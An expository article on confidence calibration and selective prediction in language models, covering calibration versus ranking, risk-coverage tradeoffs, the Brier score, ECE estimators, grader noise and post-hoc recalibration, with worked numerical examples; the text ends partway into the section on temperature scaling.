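# Confidence calibration and selective prediction in language models

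## Calibration, ranking and abstention

A confidence score is a number meant to indicate how likely an answer is to be correct, like a weather forecaster's percentage chance of rain. Language models can supply these scores too, either through the probabilities they compute while generating text or as a figure stated in the reply. Researchers who study confidence calibration test whether the scores match how often the answers are correct. In selective prediction, a system answers only the questions where its score is high and leaves the rest to a person or another system. Most of the vocabulary comes from meteorology and pattern recognition and is decades older than language models.

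Take a forecaster who announces an 80% chance of rain on a hundred different days. If it rains on eighty of them, and her 30% days and 60% days also come true at their own rates, she is calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the condition for a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Perfect calibration means

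$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every $p$, a share $p$ of its predictions with confidence $p$ is correct. No finite test can check this exactly, because confidence varies continuously and few predictions share the same value. Researchers therefore group predictions with similar confidence.

Calibration is a property of a set of cases, so a single forecast of 80% is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. A confidence score can be calibrated on trivia questions but not on arithmetic. A forecaster can also be calibrated without distinguishing one case from another. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated.

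### Right numbers, right order

The lazy forecaster lacks discrimination, which is how well a score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones (or rainy days above dry ones), whatever its numerical values. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982), a review of ways to grade forecasts, describes the opposite forecaster, who gives one number whenever the event happens and a different number whenever it doesn't. That forecaster has perfect foresight. The only possible flaw is that the two numbers may not be 1 and 0, which Yates calls "mislabeling".

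To illustrate the difference, suppose a system answers ten questions, six of them correctly, and we score the ten answers using three different methods.

| Score | On the six right answers | On the four wrong answers | Calibrated? | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.99 each | 0.95 each | No: average confidence 97%, accuracy 60% | Perfect |
| B | 0.60 each | 0.60 each | Yes | None |
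| C | 0.80 on four, 0.40 on two | 0.80 on one, 0.40 on three | Yes | Partial |

Suppose the system answers only when the score clears a cutoff. With score A and a cutoff of 0.97, it gives six answers, all of them right. Score B can't separate right answers from wrong ones, so the system either answers everything, with 40% errors, or answers nothing. With score C and a cutoff of 0.80, it gives five answers, one of them wrong. Score A works best here even though it is badly miscalibrated. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for good selective prediction.

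A cutoff uses only the order of the scores. Squaring every score in the table would destroy the calibration of B and C but leave the ranking unchanged. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that no strictly increasing transformation of the scores changes accuracy on the selected answers. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) therefore treats its own answer-or-abstain results as a measure of discrimination, not calibration.

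Calibration still helps a user choose a cutoff. Answers that score A rates at 0.95 are wrong, but a user can't tell this from the score alone, so someone has to check a batch of answers first to find out where to set the cutoff. With a calibrated score, a user can set the cutoff at 0.8 in advance and expect at most 20% errors among the accepted answers, as Luo and colleagues point out. How many answers clear that cutoff depends on discrimination, which is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

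Real models can attempt about the right share of questions and still judge poorly which ones they can solve. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. They counted a maths question as solvable if at least one of five attempts succeeded. One version of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the questions and could solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, compared with the 81.8% it would have got right by always choosing to solve. A version trained by a different method got 87.8% right.

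### Coverage and selective risk

A model abstains when it withholds an answer. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines a selective classifier as a classifier $f$ paired with a selection function $g$ that accepts or rejects each input. Usually $g$ accepts an input $x$ when its confidence score $s(x)$ is at least a threshold $\tau$.

$$\text{coverage} = E[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \neq y\}\, g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}$$

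Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. In the toy case, score C with a cutoff of 0.80 has 50% coverage and 20% selective risk, while score A with a cutoff of 0.97 has 60% coverage and zero selective risk. Neither measure is very informative alone, because a system can reach zero risk by answering very few questions. Lowering the cutoff $\tau$ traces a risk-coverage curve, which shows every combination of coverage and selective risk the score can achieve.

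A language model generates its answer piece by piece, so the timing of the decision to abstain also matters. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by when they make this decision. Deciding from the question alone wastes no computation, but it is often hard to tell from the question where the reasoning will go wrong. Waiting for the full answer makes all the evidence available but saves no computation. The paper's own method monitors the answer during generation and stops when success looks unlikely enough.

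### Where the ideas came from

Meteorologists developed most of these ideas first. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a way to grade forecasts that would not tempt US Weather Bureau forecasters to report something they didn't believe. His score, now called the Brier score, is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Brier's original version added the terms for rain and for no rain, which doubles the score. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19 on this doubled scale, while forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42.

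Brier also compared 85 forecasts with the weather that followed. It rained after 7% of the forecasts below 20%, 29% of those between 40% and 59%, and only half of those at 80% or more. The forecasts ranked the occasions sensibly but overstated the chance of rain, so Brier advised adjusting the scale. He also warned that forecasts can match observed frequencies without being useful, because the most useful forecasts are close to 0% or 100% and a forecaster may rarely make them.

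Public weather forecasts in the United States have routinely included rain probabilities since 1965. Murphy and Winkler's *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) found that forecasters could state such probabilities reliably. Yates redrew the record of one Chicago forecaster from their work, and it came much closer to perfect calibration than to perfect discrimination.

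Abstention originated separately, in machines that read printed characters. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, Chow (1957) looked for the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out the general relation between the two rates under the best rule, which rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold. Chow assumed that the designer knows all the relevant probabilities.

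El-Yaniv and Wiener dropped that assumption and asked what a learner can guarantee from examples alone, in the idealised case where some rule in a known set of candidates classifies everything correctly. Their strategy keeps every candidate that fits the training examples and rejects any new input on which those candidates disagree, so every answer it gives is certain to be right. With a finite set of candidates, the guaranteed limit on the share of rejected inputs shrinks in proportion to one over the number of examples. For linear classifiers, which form an infinite set, there is a distribution of inputs that forces any learner with a zero-error guarantee to reject everything. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* extended the idea to neural networks with a weaker guarantee. The user sets a tolerable error rate, and the classifier rejects enough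 inputs to stay below it with high probability.

### How a language model produces a probability

A neural classifier's raw output is one number per class, a logit, which can take any value. The softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax exponentiates each logit, which makes every value positive, then divides by the total so that the values sum to 1. Logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0 for the options of a multiple-choice question become 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08, so the classifier picks the top option with confidence 0.61. Doubling all four logits raises the confidence to 0.85 without changing the top option. The formula doesn't ensure that either confidence matches how often such answers are right.

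At each step, a language model is a classifier of this kind whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary (words, word fragments and punctuation marks). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation for the transformer, the standard design. The model converts each token of the text so far into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, a feed-forward block processes each position on its own, and the layer adds both results to the existing vector. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. A final matrix turns the last hidden state into logits, one for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax converts these into probabilities. The program then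 picks a token, often by drawing at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation until it picks a token that marks the end. Anyone who can run the model can also read its hidden states, so they are a second possible source of a confidence score.

Developers train language models in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's weights over a very large body of text so that it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next, which produces a base model. Post-training includes fine-tuning on example replies, training on human feedback, and reinforcement learning on checked answers, where a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The two stages affect calibration differently because pretraining scores the model's probabilities, while a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on how confident the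 model was. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that base models were often well calibrated on question answering and that instruction-tuning by reinforcement learning systematically broke this calibration.

### The probability of a string and the probability of being right

The probability of a whole reply is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. This product can be lower than the model's confidence in the answer, because the same answer can be worded in several ways. In an example from Nakkiran and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France may reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If these replies have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the model will answer Paris nine times in ten, even though no single reply has a probability above 0.5. Nakkiran and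 colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all replies with the same meaning. They estimate this total by sampling many replies and having another model reduce each to a short answer.

If a model assigns 0.9 to the answer "Paris", that is only the probability that it will answer Paris. Calibration depends on whether answers with that probability are right 90% of the time. A model that has learned a popular misconception could also assign 0.9 to it.

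Differences in wording can cause trouble even on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. Mariya (2026) found in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* that Jais-adapted-7B-chat, a small Arabic-centred model, often answered with an Arabic letter when the options were labelled with Latin ones. Across 4,927 Arabic exam questions, the Latin letters received 0.476 of its next-token probability, and the Latin and Arabic letters together received 0.926. Counting both alphabets instead of one changed the model's predicted answer on 35% of the questions but barely changed its accuracy.

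Mariya took a softmax over the option letters and used the top probability as the confidence. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, had a confidence above 0.99 on 69% of 2,816 English questions and got about a third of those wrong. These numbers are close to useless as probabilities but useful for ranking answers. When Qwen answered only the 20% of questions where its top option had the largest lead over the runner-up, its error rate fell from 43.9% to 9.8%.

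Jais shows the reverse on the Arabic questions, with good calibration after correction but poor ranking. Dividing all its logits by one fitted number cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.31 to 0.04. The gap shrank because the corrected confidence was near 0.3 for 98% of the test questions, and Jais gets 31% of the Arabic questions right. A randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

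## Measuring whether confidence matches accuracy

The evaluator runs the model on questions that were not used to train it or adjust its confidence scores, records each answer and its confidence score, and marks the answer right or wrong. The rest of the evaluation uses only the confidences $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and outcomes $y_1, \dots, y_n$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

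Answers are easy to grade when they are option letters or when a program can check them, as unit tests do for code. Free text is harder to grade because a correct reply rarely matches the reference answer word for word. Some automatic graders count the words or phrases the two texts share, usually with ROUGE or BLEU. Others use a second language model, called the judge, to decide whether the two texts mean the same thing. Both kinds of grader make mistakes, which the example below leaves out at first.

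### A hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and uses only three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. The evaluator groups answers with similar confidence into bins and draws a bar for each bin, with its height showing the share of answers that are right. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) adds a line from the top of each bar to the bin's average confidence, so the line's length shows the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, the top of every bar is on the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence. Here the tops of all three bars are 0.15 below the diagonal,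 so the model is overconfident at every level.

Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a bar based on five answers looks as reliable as one based on five hundred. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) therefore overlays the distribution of confidences on the diagram. It also displays sharpness, roughly how well the scores separate likely cases from unlikely ones, because two recalibration methods were hard to compare without it.

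Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. Write $B_m$ for the set of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ for their accuracy and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ for their average confidence. With $M$ bins,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

In the example this is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.15. Maximum calibration error (MCE) keeps only the worst bin:

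$$\text{MCE} = \max_m \big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

ECE and MCE are both 0.15 here, but they can differ widely on real data. One image classifier that Guo and colleagues recalibrated had an ECE of 0.54% and an MCE of 72.64%. A single bin with a handful of answers can produce an MCE that high. They warn that MCE is very sensitive to the choice of bins and poorly suited to small test sets.

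### Calibrated and useless

Replacing each confidence in the example with the accuracy of its bin, so that 0.95 becomes 0.80, 0.75 becomes 0.60 and 0.55 becomes 0.40, reduces ECE to zero. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.66, the overall accuracy, also reduces it to zero. The base-rate objection to ECE is that a score can get a perfect result while carrying no information about which answers are wrong. Jais, the Arabic-centred model, came close to this after correction. Rescaling can also hide a useless score in studies of generated code.

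The Brier score and log loss, two older measures, don't have this weakness. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the actual outcome.

$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big], \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A Brier score is hard to read alone, because it depends on how difficult the questions are. The skill score compares it with the Brier score of always stating the overall accuracy $\bar{y}$, which equals $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$:

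$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}.$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For $n_1$ right answers and $n_0$ wrong ones,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0} \sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\; \sum_{j:\,y_j=0} \Big[\mathbf{1}(p_i > p_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}(p_i = p_j)\Big].$$

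The example has 66 × 34 = 2,244 such pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,176 of them and ties in 712. Counting each tie as half gives (1,176 + 356) / 2,244, or about 0.68.

| Confidences | ECE | Log loss | Brier | Skill | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As given (0.95, 0.75, 0.55) | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.2225 | 0.01 | 0.68 |
| Bin accuracies (0.80, 0.60, 0.40) | 0 | 0.59 | 0.2000 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
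| Always 0.66 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.2244 | 0 | 0.50 |

The original confidences rank the answers fairly well, but their Brier score is barely better than that of a constant confidence, and their log loss is worse. The two measures differ because of the ten wrong answers at 0.95, which contribute 44% of the total log loss. A single wrong answer at 100% confidence would make the log loss infinite.

Both measures are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the true probability. That was Brier's aim in 1950. For any proper measure, as Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, recount, the expected loss splits into a calibration error and the uncertainty that would remain after perfect recalibration. When all the answers in a bin share one confidence, the split for the Brier score is

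$$\text{Brier} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\big(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\big)^2 + \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\text{acc}(B_m)\big(1 - \text{acc}(B_m)\big).$$

In the example, the calibration term is 0.0225 and the remaining uncertainty is 0.2000, which add up to a Brier score of 0.2225. Recalibration removes the first term. The second shrinks only if the confidence scores better separate right answers from wrong ones, so that the accuracy of each bin moves towards 0 or 1. For a constant confidence of 0.66, the calibration term is zero and the remaining uncertainty is the full 0.2244. Better calibration and better discrimination both improve the Brier score, so readers also need ECE and AUROC to see which of the two is lacking.

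### When the grader is wrong

Suppose a grader accepts a share $b$ of the right answers and, by mistake, a share $a$ of the wrong ones. If these rates don't depend on the model's confidence, a bin with true accuracy $m$ has a measured accuracy of

$$a + (b - a)\,m,$$

which is the relation that Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, start from. The confidences themselves stay the same, as *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes, and only the accuracy side of each gap moves.

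If a grader accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the three bins in the example appear to have accuracies of 0.74, 0.58 and 0.42 instead of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. The ECE of the original confidences rises from 0.15 to 0.18, and that of the perfectly calibrated version rises from 0 to 0.04. Testing on more questions doesn't remove this bias, because the grader keeps making errors at the same rate. Hanada and Futami add that a majority vote among several graders may not remove it either, and that recalibrating a model against faulty labels can make its true calibration worse.

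An evaluator who knows $a$ and $b$ can correct the measured accuracy by subtracting $a$ and dividing the result by $b - a$. Checking a sample of the grader's verdicts by hand gives estimates of both rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a separate calibration set to correct results from language-model judges and adds confidence intervals. Hanada and Futami can also estimate the rates without true labels, from how often two or more graders agree. This requires the graders' errors to be independent given the true label, which is a strong assumption for two language models trained on much the same text.

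Random errors affect AUROC more simply. In Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, there is a formula for a grader that flips each verdict with probability $p$, on a test set with as many right answers as wrong ones:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1 - 2p)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} + p.$$

When 10% of the correctness labels are flipped, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. Every method's AUROC moves towards 0.5, but the ranking of the methods stays the same. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, call AUROC "noisy but unbiased" under such errors. This can only be true of the comparison between methods, since the formula shifts every value except 0.5.

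Grading errors that correlate with the confidence score do more harm, because they can change which method ranks best. Santilli and colleagues document this problem with answer length. The probability of a whole reply tends to fall as the reply gets longer, and a common version of ROUGE also gives long replies lower marks. A long, correct reply then gets low confidence and is marked wrong, and this agreement makes the confidence score look good.

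Researchers compared eight confidence methods using seven ways of grading the answers, across four models and four datasets. Answer length alone, used as the confidence score, was competitive under graders based on word overlap or text similarity but came last under language-model judges. Four people also marked each of 450 answers, and the language-model judges agreed with them more closely than the other graders did.

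Ielanskyi and colleagues tested each method with the grader that made it look best. A score based on the least probable token in the reply was among the top three methods on 12.5% of the test sets under their reference grading, and on 50% with a favourable grader. Some grading errors have simple causes. The standard BLEU code returns zero if either text is shorter than four words, and most reference answers in these datasets are one or two words long. The trivia dataset TriviaQA contains the question "Kodkod, margay, oncilla and caracal are all types of what?" with the reference answer "(Wild) at", apparently a damaged "wild cat".

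They advise using tasks with an exact check where possible, and otherwise computing the AUROC under several judges and averaging the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the estimate could reach 0.04, and using four roughly halved it. Santilli and colleagues recommend first testing any judge against human labels. They also warn against using the same language model as the judge and as part of the confidence method, since its errors could then affect both the correctness judgments and the confidence scores.

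### How the bins change ECE

The choice of bins hardly matters in the hundred-answer example, because every group is overconfident by the same amount. Even a single bin gives an ECE of 0.81 − 0.66 = 0.15. The choice matters more when some groups are overconfident and others are underconfident. For example, if a model gives 50 answers at confidence 0.9 and 50 at 0.7, and 80% are correct in each group, two bins give an ECE of 0.10. A single bin gives zero, because the first group's overconfidence cancels the second group's underconfidence.

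Narrower bins prevent this cancelling but make the measured accuracy in each bin noisier. If the fifty answers at 0.95 are split into five bins of ten, with 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 right answers, the average gap for that group rises from 0.15 to 0.17, even though the model and its answers are the same. On a fixed set of answers, splitting a bin never lowers ECE. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) treats the two problems as separate parts of the total error, a binning bias and a statistical bias from having finitely many answers.

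Even perfectly calibrated confidence scores usually have an ECE above zero because of sampling noise. If 25 answers each have exactly an 80% chance of being right, their observed accuracy will miss 80% by about six percentage points on average. ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's miss, so misses above and below the expected accuracy add up instead of cancelling.

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured the size of this effect. The true calibration error of a real classifier is unknown, so they fitted smooth curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers, drew artificial test sets from the curves, and compared each estimate with the error they had built in. On 200 examples from a perfectly calibrated model, the usual ECE was systematically large. The bias grows as a model gets better calibrated, which is a problem because researchers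 use ECE to show that calibration is improving.

They also found that tests with fewer than 500 examples could reliably detect only calibration errors above 10%, and that detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 examples. Language-model test sets often have a few thousand questions or fewer, so differences of one or two points in ECE between methods are weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

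The placement of the bins matters as well as their number. Equal-width bins divide the scale from 0 to 1 into equal intervals. Equal-count bins each hold the same number of answers, and some papers call the calibration error computed with them adaptive calibration error. Confidence scores tend to cluster near 1, as those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did on medical questions. Equal-width bins then put most of the answers in the top bin and leave the others nearly empty. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins consistently gave less biased estimates of calibration error, and that the best number of bins grows with the number of examples. One of their estimators keeps adding equal-count bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next.

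Two widely cited papers compute ECE differently. Guo and colleagues take the top prediction for each input and use 15 equal-width bins, which became the most common choice. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study of Anthropic's models, uses 10 equal-count bins. Its ECE covers only the most likely option of each multiple-choice question, but its calibration charts include every option.

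The average gap between confidence and accuracy is usually smaller when every answer option is counted, not just the top one. Suppose a model gives its top option a probability of 0.90 on four-option questions and that option is correct 80% of the time, with the remaining probability and correct answers spread evenly over the other three. The top option has a gap of 0.10. Each of the others has a stated probability of 0.033 and is correct 6.7% of the time, a gap of 0.033. Averaged over all four options, the calibration error is 0.05, half the figure for the top option alone. ECE values can't be meaningfully compared unless each is reported with its number of bins, type of bins, sample size and choice of options.

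### Measures without bins

Part of the difficulty is that ECE itself, even without binning, can jump when confidence barely changes. Suppose a model gets half of its answers right and its confidence is always 0.5, so it is perfectly calibrated. If its confidence shifts to 0.501 on the right answers and 0.499 on the wrong ones, the true calibration error jumps from zero to 0.499, because answers at 0.501 are always right and answers at 0.499 are always wrong. Ten equal-width bins also give 0.499, since an edge at 0.5 separates the two groups, but fifteen give zero because both groups fall in the same bin.

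Real data can't rule out such cases, because a continuous score rarely takes exactly the same value twice. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) show how large the problem is for the squared form of the error. If a score can take any value in an interval around 0.5, then for any estimator there is some distribution of data on which its average misses the true error by 0.125 or nearly as much, and collecting more data doesn't help. Every usable method has to either assume that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence or measure something other than ECE.

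Smooth calibration error, which Kakade and Foster introduced in 2008, measures something else. It multiplies each difference between outcome and confidence by a weight $w(p_i)$ and looks for the weights that expose the largest average error:

$$\text{smCE} = \sup_{w}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(p_i)\,(y_i - p_i).$$

The weights must lie between −1 and 1 and can't change faster than the confidence does. In the nudged example, 0.501 and 0.499 must get almost the same weight, so the differences nearly cancel and the measure stays close to zero. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) notes that this measure is continuous in the predictions, unlike ECE, and that it tracks the distance to calibration (how far the predictions would have to move to become perfectly calibrated).

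SmoothECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran proposed in 2023, stays closer to ECE but replaces the bins with a moving average. At each level of confidence, it averages the differences $y_i - p_i$ for answers with similar confidence, giving closer ones more weight. It then averages the absolute values of the results. The method chooses the window's width from the data. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists its speed and lack of settings as advantages, but says its definition is harder to interpret.

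Nakkiran and colleagues used SmoothECE in their study of base and instruction-tuned models, fixing the window at 0.05 so that readers could compare the results with ordinary ECE. The guarantee with that window is rather loose, since SmoothECE can be up to 21 times the distance to calibration. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) points out that SmoothECE also rates a model as well calibrated when the model always predicts the base rate, so the base-rate objection still applies.

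Chatterjee and Barber propose rankECE, which needs neither bins nor a window. Sort the answers by confidence, multiply each difference between outcome and confidence by that of its neighbour, and average:

$$\widehat{\text{rankECE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (y_i - p_i)(y_{i+1} - p_{i+1}).$$

For a calibrated score, positive and negative products cancel on average because chance affects each answer independently. When the score is overconfident, both differences tend to be negative, so their product tends to be positive. The result estimates the squared calibration error and, on average, never exceeds it. Language models that state round figures such as 90% produce many tied scores, and the paper extends the definition to cover ties.

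Berta and colleagues treat estimating calibration error as a prediction task. If a score is miscalibrated, some correction would improve its loss, and the best possible improvement equals the calibration error. Their estimator, V-ECE, splits the test answers into five parts, fits a correction on four, measures the improvement on the fifth, and repeats this for each part. They design the loss so that the improvement is in the same units as ordinary ECE. A poor correction improves the loss less than the best one would, so on average V-ECE can underestimate the calibration error but not overestimate it. Ordinary ECE in effect fits and measures the correction on the same answers, so noise pushes the result up.

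One study tested 17 estimators of calibration error on 176 two-class classifiers for tabular data, using artificial labels so that the true error was known. For the absolute error, which is what ECE measures, a variant of V-ECE was slightly more accurate than the rest, and the default version tied with plain ECE using 15 equal-count bins. SmoothECE and the usual equal-width ECE were less accurate. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same answers overestimated the error on 69% to 98% of the test sets, while the V-ECE variants overestimated it on 13% to 34%. For the squared error, V-ECE was again the most accurate, but its estimate was typically only 37% of the true value.

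Many of these two-class models were already well calibrated and none was a language model, so the ranking of the estimators may not carry over to language models. The field hasn't settled on a replacement for ECE, which Chatterjee and Barber still described as the most widely used measure in September 2026. When the outcome is whether an answer is right, equal-count bins are an easy improvement on the usual equal-width ones. Running V-ECE alongside them gives one estimate that tends to be too high and another that tends to be too low, and a wide gap between the two is a sign that the test set is too small.

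## Recalibrating a trained classifier

Developers can often correct a model's confidence without retraining it, which is called post-hoc recalibration. They run the trained classifier on labelled examples kept out of training, then use the results to fit a small function that turns its scores into better probabilities. Mariya used the most common form on Jais, dividing all the logits by one fitted number. Most post-hoc methods became established in image and document classification, where Guo and colleagues compared six of them in 2017.

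### Why image classifiers were overconfident

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues later found that newer networks were not well calibrated. They compared LeNet, a five-layer network design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the ResNet was more accurate but far too confident. In their main results, LeNet had a test error of 44.9% and an ECE of 4.85%, compared with 27.8% and 16.53% for the ResNet.

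Guo and colleagues then varied the design of the networks. Adding layers to a ResNet or making each layer wider raised its ECE substantially, although both changes can reduce classification errors. Batch normalization, which keeps the values inside a network in a steady range during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving the ResNet's calibration well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Designers had been reducing weight decay, and the best image classifiers of 2015 used about a tenth as much as earlier ones. Guo and colleagues don't claim to have shown that any of these features causes overconfidence.

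They attribute this to the networks overfitting the log loss, which training minimises. Once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. Multiplying all its logits by a number above 1 raises its confidence without changing any prediction. For a correctly classified training image, raising the confidence from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the loss by only 0.009. For a misclassified test image in a two-class task, the same change raises the loss from 4.6 to 6.9.

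When a variant of the 110-layer ResNet was training on CIFAR-100, its learning rate was cut to a tenth after 250 passes through the training data, and both the error and the log loss on test images dropped immediately. Over the rest of training, the test error fell from 29% to 27% but the log loss got worse, because the network was getting better at picking the class and worse at estimating how likely it was to be right. Stopping at the lowest log loss would have given better probabilities but lowered accuracy by about two points, so it makes sense to finish training and correct the confidence afterwards.

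Network size can't fully explain overconfidence. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) cites theoretical work in which even simple regression models with few parameters relative to their amount of data are overconfident.

### The corrections and their parameters

With two classes, a network needs only one logit $z$, and its probability for the positive class is $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

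Histogram binning sorts held-out examples into bins by predicted probability, then replaces each new prediction with the share of positives in its bin. If 60% of the held-out examples with predictions between 0.7 and 0.8 are positive, a new prediction of 0.74 becomes 0.60.

Isotonic regression also chooses the edges of the bins from the data. Its only constraint is that the corrected probability never falls as the original one rises. Suppose five held-out examples, in order of increasing score, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third outcomes are in the wrong order, so both are replaced by their average, and the corrected values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Bayesian binning into quantiles averages the corrections from many possible sets of bins, giving more weight to sets that make the held-out labels more probable.

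Platt scaling, which Platt introduced in 1999, fits a smooth curve with two parameters:

$$q = \sigma(az + b).$$

The parameter $a$ scales the logits, and $b$ shifts them. Both are fitted by minimising log loss on the held-out examples.

With more than two classes, the binning methods and isotonic regression need a separate correction for each class against all the others. The corrected values then have to be divided by their total so that they sum to 1. Platt scaling extends more directly. If $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of $K$ logits, matrix scaling computes

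$$\mathbf{q} = \text{softmax}(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}),$$

where $\mathbf{W}$ is a $K \times K$ matrix and $\mathbf{b}$ a list of $K$ shifts. Each corrected logit can therefore depend on all the original ones. Vector scaling allows only the diagonal of $\mathbf{W}$ to differ from zero, so each class has its own multiplier and shift. Temperature scaling uses one positive number $T$ for everything:

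$$\mathbf{q} = \text{softmax}(\mathbf{z}/T).$$

| Numbers to fit | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Matrix scaling | 110 | 10,100 | 1,001,000 |

### Fitting a temperature

For an input with logits 4, 2 and 0, the softmax at $T = 1$ gives the top class a probability of 0.87. At $T = 2$ the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the top probability falls to 0.67. The order of the classes stays the same, so temperature scaling never changes which class the model picks or how accurate it is. A very high temperature pushes every class's probability towards $1/K$, and a temperature near zero gives almost all the probability to the top class.

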